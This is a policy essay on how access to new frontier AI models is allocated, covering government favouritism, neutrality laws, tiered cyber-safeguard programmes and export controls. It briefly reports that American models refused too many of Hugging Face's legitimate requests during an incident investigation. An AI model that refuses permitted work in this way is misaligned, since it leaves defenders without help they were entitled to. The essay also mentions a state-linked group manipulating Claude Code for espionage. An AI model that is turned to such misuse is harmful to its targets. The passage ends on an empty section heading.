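Writing for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that government should stay neutral between companies. They oppose federal shareholdings in AI companies, partly because they think officials are bad at predicting which companies will succeed, and they cite a 1998 headline declaring that Yahoo had won the search wars. The same doubt applies to officials' guesses about which companies will make the best use of a new model.

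No one has measured how much early access is worth. Thirteen days of early access to GPT-5.6 probably made little difference to most companies, and excluded companies can sometimes find a substitute. On July 17 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, according to The Next Web. But the trusted-partner stage has no fixed time limit, and a lead of several months could be worth far more.

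### Favouritism and retaliation

A separate argument is that officials who decide which companies get access can reward friends and punish critics, and outsiders will struggle to prove it. According to this argument, the officials choose by secret criteria, they have political and sometimes financial interests in the outcome, and the companies depend on them for other things. The conclusion is that the government should give up the choice or make it by published rules.

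The premise about dependence is well supported. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the executive branch grants the export licences for AI chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may buy. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about what officials could demand in return for approval. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he imagines one administration asking a developer to prove its model will not help build cyber weapons, and a later one asking why the model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China as a precedent. It began registering algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments of public generative AI services in 2023, and its regulators came to withhold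 approval until a model met their ideological demands. American courts are a stronger check than Chinese ones, but they can help only if a developer is willing to sue.

Favouritism could escape notice, as in a hypothetical from the Center for American Progress in which only the Republican National Committee gets a new model before an election. The committee could use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, and would also have a better general-purpose model for writing, research and data analysis. Officials could defend the choice as a security measure, because foreign hackers do target campaigns. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone networks and gained the ability to intercept the calls and texts of Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris when they were candidates.

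Same-day access would make this favour impossible. Same-criteria access would make it much harder, because if one party qualifies as a likely target of foreign hackers, the other should too. A vague criterion such as "important to national security" would still give officials wide discretion, so the wording of the criteria matters as much as their publication. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with legal safeguards, and does not demand same-day access.

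No one has shown that officials have chosen recipients for political reasons. The closest evidence of retaliation comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the two courts that examined it disagreed.

### Rules that companies can contest

A company can effectively challenge a decision about its access only if it knows what standard officials applied. If the same standard applies to every company, it can also point to a similar competitor that officials treated better. These are reasons to use the same criteria for every company, including those that will have to wait for access.

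In an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration how officials would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently, and whether an affected company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also argued that a hospital or an allied government may avoid building an American model into its work if officials could cut off access without warning, and may choose a Chinese model instead.

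Investors had commercial reasons to agree. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that he supported clear regulation but that building with "a moving target" was hard, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Groups ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity signed the September coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They accept that officials may need to withhold portions of the White House framework but want its standards, requirements and structure made public.

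### More users, more discoveries

The remaining argument is that wider access should produce better products and safeguards, if developers learn from what users find. Nobody can predict all the good uses of a general-purpose model, and people in different trades will notice different uses and faults. OpenAI holds a cautious version of this view, saying that it learns most by releasing systems "carefully" and improving them over time.

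The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed how restrictions can hinder a legitimate user. According to the senators, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. Hugging Face needed a quick way to prove that it was the victim and get a less restricted version, which same-day access to a heavily filtered model would not have provided.

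This argument supports wide access better than simultaneous access. If everyone else gets a model a month after the first users, society loses a month of discoveries but not the later ones. Malicious users also find faults, and they have no reason to report them.

### Inns, telegraphs and AI models

English courts have required innkeepers not to discriminate unfairly between customers since at least the fourteenth century. A common carrier is a business that must carry goods or messages for anyone who pays, on reasonable terms. It does not normally have to treat every customer identically, but it must treat similarly situated customers alike. It can charge a customer more for a larger job, but not for competing with the carrier's subsidiary.

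Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, traced the American history of equal access for a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026). In 1846 Samuel Morse's telegraph company adopted the rule that "the first to come shall be first served", with priority for government messages in great public emergencies. New York made the principle state law two years later. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones by adding the words "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph. In the Carterfone decision of 1968, federal regulators stopped AT&T from discriminating against other firms' equipment. Ramzanali credits that decision with enabling answering machines, fax machines and modems, which AT&T might never have developed.

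*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) argues that Congress should put AI developers under a similar duty. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also competed with Windsurf through its own coding tool, Claude Code. Some users left Windsurf for its rivals, and OpenAI's purchase never went through.

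The draft law by Ramzanali and Rajan, modelled on the Communications Act of 1934, would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and the versions of a model they can use. A developer could still sell a faster service at a higher price. When computing power was short, it could not favour companies it had invested in. It also could not use customers' confidential information to compete with them, and it would have to publish its prices and its policies for refusing or prioritising customers.

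In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal propose wider rules that would require chip makers and cloud providers, as well as model developers, to "serve all comers neutrally". They would also consider structural separation, which stops a company from owning businesses that depend on its infrastructure. Railway law once kept railways out of the coal trade, for instance, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge competitors or refuse to carry their coal. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the case for neutrality to a general audience in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Wheeler once chaired the federal agency that regulates telephone and broadband companies.

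Suppose Heron's developer gives a large bank the model six weeks early and refuses a rival bank of the same size. Under the draft law, the rival could complain that two similar customers had received different versions. A twelve-person software firm would have a weaker complaint, because the developer could argue that a breach at the bank would harm far more people. The developer could also rely on an exception for preventing misuse and responding to security threats. The draft would move the market towards same-criteria and same-terms access by making developers publish their policies and justify differences in treatment. It would not guarantee same-day access, because developers could use these defences.

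### Where the comparison breaks down

The old rules worked best when customers had no alternative. A telephone customer in 1960 could not easily switch to another network, but an AI company can often switch models. The market is still concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 per cent of spending on access to models in 2025. But OpenAI's share had fallen from half to 27 per cent in about two years, so the leader's position was not secure. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that AI may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has great power for the few months before a rival catches up. If they are right, neutrality matters most just after a release, which is also when selective access applies.

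A bigger difference is that AI models can be more dangerous. A telegraph helps a criminal communicate, but a model like Heron could find the flaw and write the attack. Ramzanali admits that the telecommunications precedents are imperfect, and he wants mandatory government testing before models are released. His two proposals work together if the government first decides whether a model is safe enough to sell and the developer then sells it without favouritism. They are harder to combine if officials judge the model safe for some customers but not others, because someone must then choose the customers.

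Timing also weakens the comparison with railways. A shipper who won a complaint about a railway's prices could benefit for years, but the partner stage for GPT-5.6 ended before any regulator could have ruled on a complaint. Requiring developers to publish rules in advance would help more here than a right to complain later.

Common-carrier rules also restrain the company, but much of the present dispute concerns the government. The draft law would let a developer refuse any organisation on a federal list of national security, intelligence or law-enforcement risks, so a hostile administration could exclude a company by listing it. However, the draft's protection for developers that obey a law, regulation or court order would not cover those that follow an informal government request. If the draft had been law in June 2026, OpenAI could have told officials that limiting GPT-5.6 to their preferred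 customers would be illegal, unless the security exception applied.

Glenn Lockwood, in critical notes on Sitaraman and Pascal's paper, asks whether antitrust law already covers the problem. It might cover a case like Windsurf, but Ramzanali and Rajan reply that antitrust lawsuits are slow and deal with only one developer at a time. Antitrust law would also do little about a list that government officials drew up.

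### Attackers, keystone defenders and freedom of contract

Opponents of same-day access point out that "every company" includes careless companies and fronts for criminals. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because it feared misuse, and that fear has a factual basis. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-linked group had manipulated Claude Code, a product on general sale, into automating most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets.

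Supporters of same-criteria access can answer that a published test may exclude anyone who fails it. OpenAI takes roughly this position. It wants defensive tools to reach people broadly, but writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". But an attacker can study a published test and set up a company that passes it, and OpenAI concedes on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks will not stop all misuse. Hand-picking companies has limits too, as the reported unauthorised use of Mythos in April suggests. The objection is therefore strong against same-day access to a model with weak safeguards, but much weaker against published criteria.

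Another objection to equal access is that some companies protect far more people than others. Advocates of differential access would therefore give companies such as Microsoft access first. Glasswing's results support giving these companies the model early, but they don't support making others wait.

A developer or government could turn that reasoning into a published criterion. If the criterion were that a breach would affect at least 100 million people, every company that met it could apply, including JPMorganChase's largest competitors. This would prevent arbitrary choices between similar companies but would still favour big ones. Limiting early access to security work would reduce their commercial advantage. OpenAI already restricts Trusted Access to defensive work on systems that members own or have permission to test. Under such a limit, a bank could use the model to find flaws in its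 payment system but not to design a new product. The developer would need to check how the bank was using the model, which raises problems of privacy and enforcement.

OpenAI also questions whether anyone should make such rankings, saying it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That objection is fair when a developer can serve everyone who qualifies, but less helpful when there is too little computing power to serve them all, because someone must then decide who gets access first.

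Defenders of free markets object to neutrality rules for a different reason. A private company may normally choose its customers, and a duty to serve competitors could reduce its reward for building a better model. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI reflects this view. Huddleston and DeHaven likewise argue that private firms should remain independent, and that the people who design AI systems have free-expression rights in their work. The free-expression argument has little force against a neutrality rule like the one Ramzanali and Rajan propose, because it would not dictate what a model says. The argument about choosing customers is stronger, but Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a developer with power over thousands of dependent businesses is not an ordinary seller, and that they would still let it refuse customers for reasons such as security or crime.

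Even if developers should be free to choose their customers, that does not give the government the right to choose for them. Someone can consistently think that Anthropic was entitled to drop Windsurf and that officials should not have interfered with OpenAI's customer list.

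## What prevents equal access in practice?

A law that made developers treat all their customers alike would not cover the developers' own staff, who use each new model before anyone outside can buy it. After the release, companies with the same right to use the model still differ in money, staff and ability to pass security checks, and there may not be enough computing power for all of them.

### The developer goes first

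OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. In October 2026, agents completed without help 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes these figures from a report OpenAI published in November, and cautions that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

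Some of the best results came from models that no customer could use at the time. On October 6 OpenAI published mathematical results that an internal model had produced. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, its engineers used them to complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. A software company that needed a similar migration had to wait for the release. Before the release, the models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

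METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also measured the effect of AI in general, and it is unknown how much of that effect comes from having a model before anyone else.

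Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who use a model early learn how to organise work around it, and a customer does not get that knowledge by buying the model. Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, makes a similar point about OpenAI and adds that large budgets let developers apply what they learn at scale. Staff outside research gain this experience too. OpenAI found that its legal department's median use of agents and chatbots was 13 times as high in June as in the previous November. If OpenAI entered a new line of business in competition with its customers, it would start with more experience using the models than they have.

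### What limits on internal use would cost

Equal-access rules, including the neutrality law that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted, govern how a developer treats one customer relative to another. They don't cover use by the developer's own staff, such as Anthropic's engineers. Even structural separation, which might make a developer give up its coding product, would let it use each model to help build the next one.

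A government that wanted to remove this advantage would have to restrict internal use directly. It could set a maximum time between a model's first internal use and its release, but that would push developers to release models before they had finished testing them. A ban on internal use before release would stop the testing unless it exempted safety work, and officials would then have to distinguish safety work from product development. The exemption could be large. For over two weeks last summer, most of the computing power that OpenAI devoted to one kind of training experiment on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

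OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also offers some evidence on how much limiting a model's use disrupts research. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined the model to research environments with higher security. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to these Astra experiments fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. This was one week at one company, and experiments on older models may teach researchers less. Still, it suggests that limiting a single model disrupts research less, and removes less of the developer's advantage, than one might expect.

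A limit on all AI assistance would slow progress much more. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, in a month without AI help it would lose roughly 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 months of progress at that old pace, or about three weeks. A ban on only the newest model would slow progress less, because staff could return to the previous one. The restriction on employees that Axios reported for the government's 30-day review would cover only the newest model.

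### Who gets the computing power?

Each answer from a closed model uses processor time. The developer can use many of the same processors to train its next model, as OpenAI's quick reallocation in August illustrates for research work. When demand exceeds supply, the developer therefore first decides how much computing power to leave for customers, then divides it among them.

Suppose the developer of Heron can supply customers with 100 units of computing power a day. A bank wants 90 units and 30 small firms want one each, for a total of 120. The developer could use any of these rules:

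- **Highest bidder first.** If the bank outbids everyone, it gets its 90 units and only ten of the small firms get anything.
- **Equal percentage cuts.** Every customer gets about 83 per cent of what it asked for.
- **Smallest requests first.** All 30 small firms get a full unit, and the bank gets 70.

Each rule applies the same terms to everyone, but the number of small firms that get full service ranges from none to 30, depending on the rule. A law that only required "equal access" would let the developer choose the rule. A regulator could make developers publish the rule they use or reserve some capacity for small customers, but reserving capacity would leave less for other customers.

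Developers ration access partly by price. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a fifth less than for the previous versions (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). An optional fast mode produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Anyone with access to the model can buy the faster service, but a company racing to beat a competitor or stop an intruder gets more out of the model if it can afford to pay double.

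### The cost of using a model well

The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of serious use. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, which comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay list price for its own models, so a customer would probably pay more for the same computing.

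Companies with the same AI product differ in how much they use it and in how they use it, and money is only part of the reason. Developments Today's *Enterprise AI may be entering a new phase of inequality* reports OpenAI's finding that firms at the 95th percentile of usage generated 3.5 times as much AI output per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much a year earlier. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 21 per cent of weekly users at these leading firms used plugins, which connect an agent to the company's data and tools, compared with 9 per cent at typical firms and 95 per cent at OpenAI itself.

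These comparisons do not prove that a lack of skilled staff holds typical firms back, because OpenAI chose the leading firms by how much they used its products, and some companies may have little need for agents. But someone has to connect a model to a company's systems and check its work, and a small firm may have no one free to do this.

### One model with several sets of safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so an approved Mythos user can get an answer to a request that Fable would block. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the first version of Fable were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A security company would probably trigger them more often, because its ordinary work consists of the requests most likely to be blocked.

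With tiered access, a developer can sell a dangerous model to everyone on the same day and still limit its most dangerous uses. But two companies with the same model can then get very different help from it, so the argument about access shifts from who gets the model to which safeguards apply to each company.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work. Organisations doing biomedical research apply through a separate programme.

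| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

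An organisation applying for Defense Access must verify its identity, describe its security work, and confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The login rules become stricter on December 15. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so officials influence who receives it, even though the criteria are partly public.

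Reviewers' time also limits access. Anthropic was missing its two-week target for Red Team Access applications this autumn because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI added higher tiers to its vetted programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April 2026. The top tier offered a separately trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, whereas Anthropic uses the same model and changes its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that this model could check a program for flaws without its source code. According to OpenAI, participants included US Bank.

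The contract may deter smaller applicants more than the identity check does. If someone uses a participating organisation's access in breach of the programme's terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs. Under the addendum published by OpenAI, the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. One employee's misuse could therefore bankrupt a small company, while a large one can insure itself or absorb the loss.

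### Knowing the customer

A registration number shows that a company exists, but not who controls it. Anthropic's ban on companies controlled from China or Russia applies wherever they operate, as Mosk notes. To apply it to an American subsidiary of a Singaporean holding company, Anthropic has to find out who owns the holding company, and perhaps who owns its owners. Honest applicants with complicated ownership may wait longest, while a front company can present a simple structure with a hired director.

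A vetted customer could also give unvetted people access to a model through its products. By default, Anthropic's verification covers only internal use, on the applicant's own code, products and systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let an applicant's customers query the model directly. This closes the gap in vetting, but it also stops companies from offering such products.

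A customer that passes every check might still use the model to train a competing one. At Mythos 5.2's standard price, a billion tokens of answers cost $40,000 plus the price of the questions, so cost alone would not deter a serious rival. A developer can forbid this and look for suspicious patterns in stored requests, but a rival can make those patterns harder to spot by spreading its questions over many accounts. An equal-access law would therefore need an exception that lets developers refuse customers that copy their models. The exception would be easy to write but hard to enforce, and a developer could also use it to refuse a competitor that had copied nothing.

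Another problem is that Anthropic normally requires companies in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse. Unless they qualify for an exemption, the companies that most need to find flaws in their systems must therefore trust Anthropic with descriptions of those flaws.

### A hospital software firm and a bank

Suppose a large bank and a twelve-person firm that makes scheduling software for rural hospitals both apply for Mythos 5.2 on the same day in early December 2026. Each wants to find flaws in its own software. The quantities of code and the repair times below are invented, but the prices and conditions are Anthropic's.

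The firm and the bank pay the same price per token. If a full search of the firm's software requires 500 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, it costs $6,000 ($4,000 for input and $2,000 for output). The bank has 200 times as much code, so its search costs $1.2 million. The firm can probably afford one search. But if two of its engineers used agents as intensively as the median OpenAI researcher, they would spend $1.2 million a year, which is probably far more than the firm can afford.

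Vetting is easier for the small firm than it may seem. Searching its own product counts as internal use, so the firm can apply for Defense Access and may get an answer in two days. The bank can do the same, and can also apply for Red Team Access for the specialists who attack its systems with permission. The firm has no such specialists and would have to hire a testing company that has its own approval. The firm also cannot currently use the model to add an assistant to its software that answers hospital staff's questions about suspicious logins, because Anthropic does not yet approve such products. This restriction does not affect the bank as long as only its employees use the model.

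If computing power runs short, the bank can pay for fast mode or sign a large contract. The firm has little to bargain with.

The biggest difference is in how quickly the firm and the bank can fix the flaws once the model has found them. Suppose the model finds 60 real flaws in the firm's product, and the firm's one available engineer can repair and test three a week, so the work takes 20 weeks. The bank has 1,200 flaws, but its 100 engineers, working at the same speed, finish in four weeks.

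| Gap between the two | Could a rule close it? |
|---|---|
| Price per token | Yes, by requiring published prices and banning unexplained discounts |
| Cost of heavy use | Only if someone pays a subsidy |
| Vetting | Mostly, through public criteria, deadlines, appeals and a cap on small firms' liability |
| Computing power | Partly, by reserving capacity for small customers |
| Staff to repair the flaws | No, the firm needs people or money to hire them |

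Most existing subsidies would not reach this firm. In June Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with weekly technical training, according to Hoodline (2026). A county-run hospital might qualify, but a private supplier would not. In February OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, a record that a firm without security specialists is unlikely to have. Governments could extend such schemes to hospital suppliers and let them spend the money on engineers as well as tokens. The firm could also pay an approved security company to run the search and check the results, so that its own engineer could focus on writing the repairs.

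## What happens to companies and governments outside the United States?

Proposals for equal access mostly come from American writers and would work through American law, so "every company" usually means every company in the United States. The neutrality law that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted, for example, protects a developer that obeys a law, regulation or court order. If the Commerce Department banned exports of a model, the model's developer could stop serving a French bank without breaking its duty to treat similar customers alike.

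Foreigners are also the easiest people to exclude. No law clearly lets a president withhold a model from Americans, so a worried official will tend to use export law, which applies to allies and rivals alike unless officials write in a distinction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did so. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total ban, and all other countries had a cap on the computing power they could import. Some allies in the middle group complained. The June directive to Anthropic had no such groups, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese software company.

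### What foreign users lost in June

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Companies that used Fable 5 through a big cloud platform lost it at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on the developer and no cloud provider could keep the model running. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, complained that the cut-off hurt cyber defenders, the people it was meant to protect. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also lost access.

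Users outside the United States had almost no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' continuity plans cover suppliers that fail, but Anthropic had not failed and could not legally have restored the service. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit, which concerned its staff in Canada, ended without a ruling. Foreign governments could only protest. The French president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

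Americans got access back first. Under the letter of June 26, a French engineer at an approved American utility could use Mythos 5, but a French utility could not. Partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. There is no public list of the foreign partners that have since received Mythos 5, or of any foreign governments with early access under the August framework.

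Britain is a partial exception, because its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A few weeks of testing is some help to a government, but it does not let the country's hospitals or power companies use the model. The US government also jointly reviews every application from foreign security teams for the highest tier of Anthropic's current programme. A German grid operator that applied would be asking the US government for permission to test its own network with the model.

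### Access as a part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, argue that this dependence has become a security problem because frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, another state can withdraw them within days, and hardly any country can build its own.

For the first step, they cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. AI also helps defenders. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average, though they may also be better run in other ways. If a country's attackers have the best models and its defenders do not, the country is vulnerable in the same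 way as a badly funded organisation with old computers.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger lies mostly in the future. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They advise poor countries that money spent fixing these failings almost certainly gives more protection today than the same amount spent training a model.

They cite the events of June 2026 as evidence for the second step. Although this was a single episode that ended within weeks, they argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and that the review process created by Executive Order 14409 points to a lasting change.

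The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and they produced all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about five megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

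Older AI capabilities become easier to reproduce over time. By one estimate, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power needed to train today's best model could match it in about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10), or sooner with better chips. But by then an adversary could be using a model two years newer.

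Competition among developers gives foreign buyers less protection from government restrictions than the number of developers suggests. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. But this index doesn't measure how many governments control access, and a dozen developers in two countries are subject to only two sets of export controls. Further up the supply chain, there are also few companies: advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

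### What a dependent country can do

**Negotiated guarantees.** Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to ask for published criteria, consultation before a restriction, exceptions for allies, and the right to buy a fallback. Some countries have something to bargain with, such as the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. A guarantee could prevent another cut-off without warning, but it would be least reliable in an emergency, when American officials who believed a model was dangerous would have a strong reason to break it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Guarantees may also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return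 for an AI partnership. A contract with the developer is weaker still, because Anthropic could not have given its customers more than the 90 minutes' notice it received.

**Computing at home.** A country can run models for its government and critical infrastructure in data centres it controls, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This only helps with models whose weights the country holds, so a French data centre could not have kept Fable 5 running in June. The chips also come from abroad, and about 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. But installed chips normally keep working after an export ban, so the country would lose capability gradually rather than all at once.

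**Open-weight models.** No government can switch off a model that a country has stored on its own machines. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, is good enough to be a serious fallback for general work, although it trails the best closed models at hacking tasks. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so a ministry gains little by downloading the weights without buying the hardware. It could use a copy hosted by another company, but that company could also withdraw access.

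Access to new open models is less certain than access to the copies already in circulation. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered trade blacklisting, as well as making American companies that host Chinese models accept liability for any security breach. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, which represents 179 founders and companies, urged the administration to base safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are public. China might also restrict supply. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

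**Regional pooling.** Small states can share a supercomputer that none could afford alone. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has some 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. Pooling on this scale should be enough to run good models and train useful ones, though probably not to keep up with the leaders. The members would also need to agree in advance whose hospitals and power grids get to use the machines first during a crisis.

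These remedies work better together. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus a stored open-weight model and regular practice in switching to it. A withdrawal like the one in June would then leave users with worse tools instead of none. In a June 5 memorandum, the US government similarly told its own security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

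Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and is investing £500 million in domestic AI, while a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model. Britain still lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. This kind of investment can provide a decent fallback, but continued access to American frontier models depends on diplomacy.

### China's draft export controls

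On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. The consultation closed on November 15. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect.

The draft would ban some exports outright. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include technology for automatically generating malicious code, and the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft would also restrict AI-assisted searching for software flaws, a capability of Mythos Preview that worried Washington, so exporters would need a licence.

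The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) sets out the draft's thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranked among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not restrict the published versions of Kimi and Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt.

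China's commerce ministry said an export occurs when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Under that definition, a foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface receives no technology, but installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export. Developers that publish a new model's weights, or run it in their own cloud abroad, would qualify for automatic licences.

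| | American directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two named models | 23 AI technologies, most with technical thresholds |
| A foreign customer sends requests over the internet | Needs a licence | Not an export |
| A foreign customer installs an unpublished model | Needs a licence | Needs a licence if the model is restricted |
| Weights that are already public | Not relevant, as both models were closed | Exempt |
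| Warning | None | A month's consultation, but immediate registration |

The difference partly reflects what each government feared. American officials worried about what foreigners could do with a running model. China's ministry also mentioned misuse, but its rules focus on who acquires the technology. Rong links the rules to Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose makers moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026.

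The rules seem to have delayed developers very little so far. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release open models and license technology abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Neither company immediately confirmed it.

The exemption means only that online access is not a technology export under this list. China could still restrict foreign customers' access through another rule, as its officials were reportedly considering in July.

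### Security, trust and Chinese competitors

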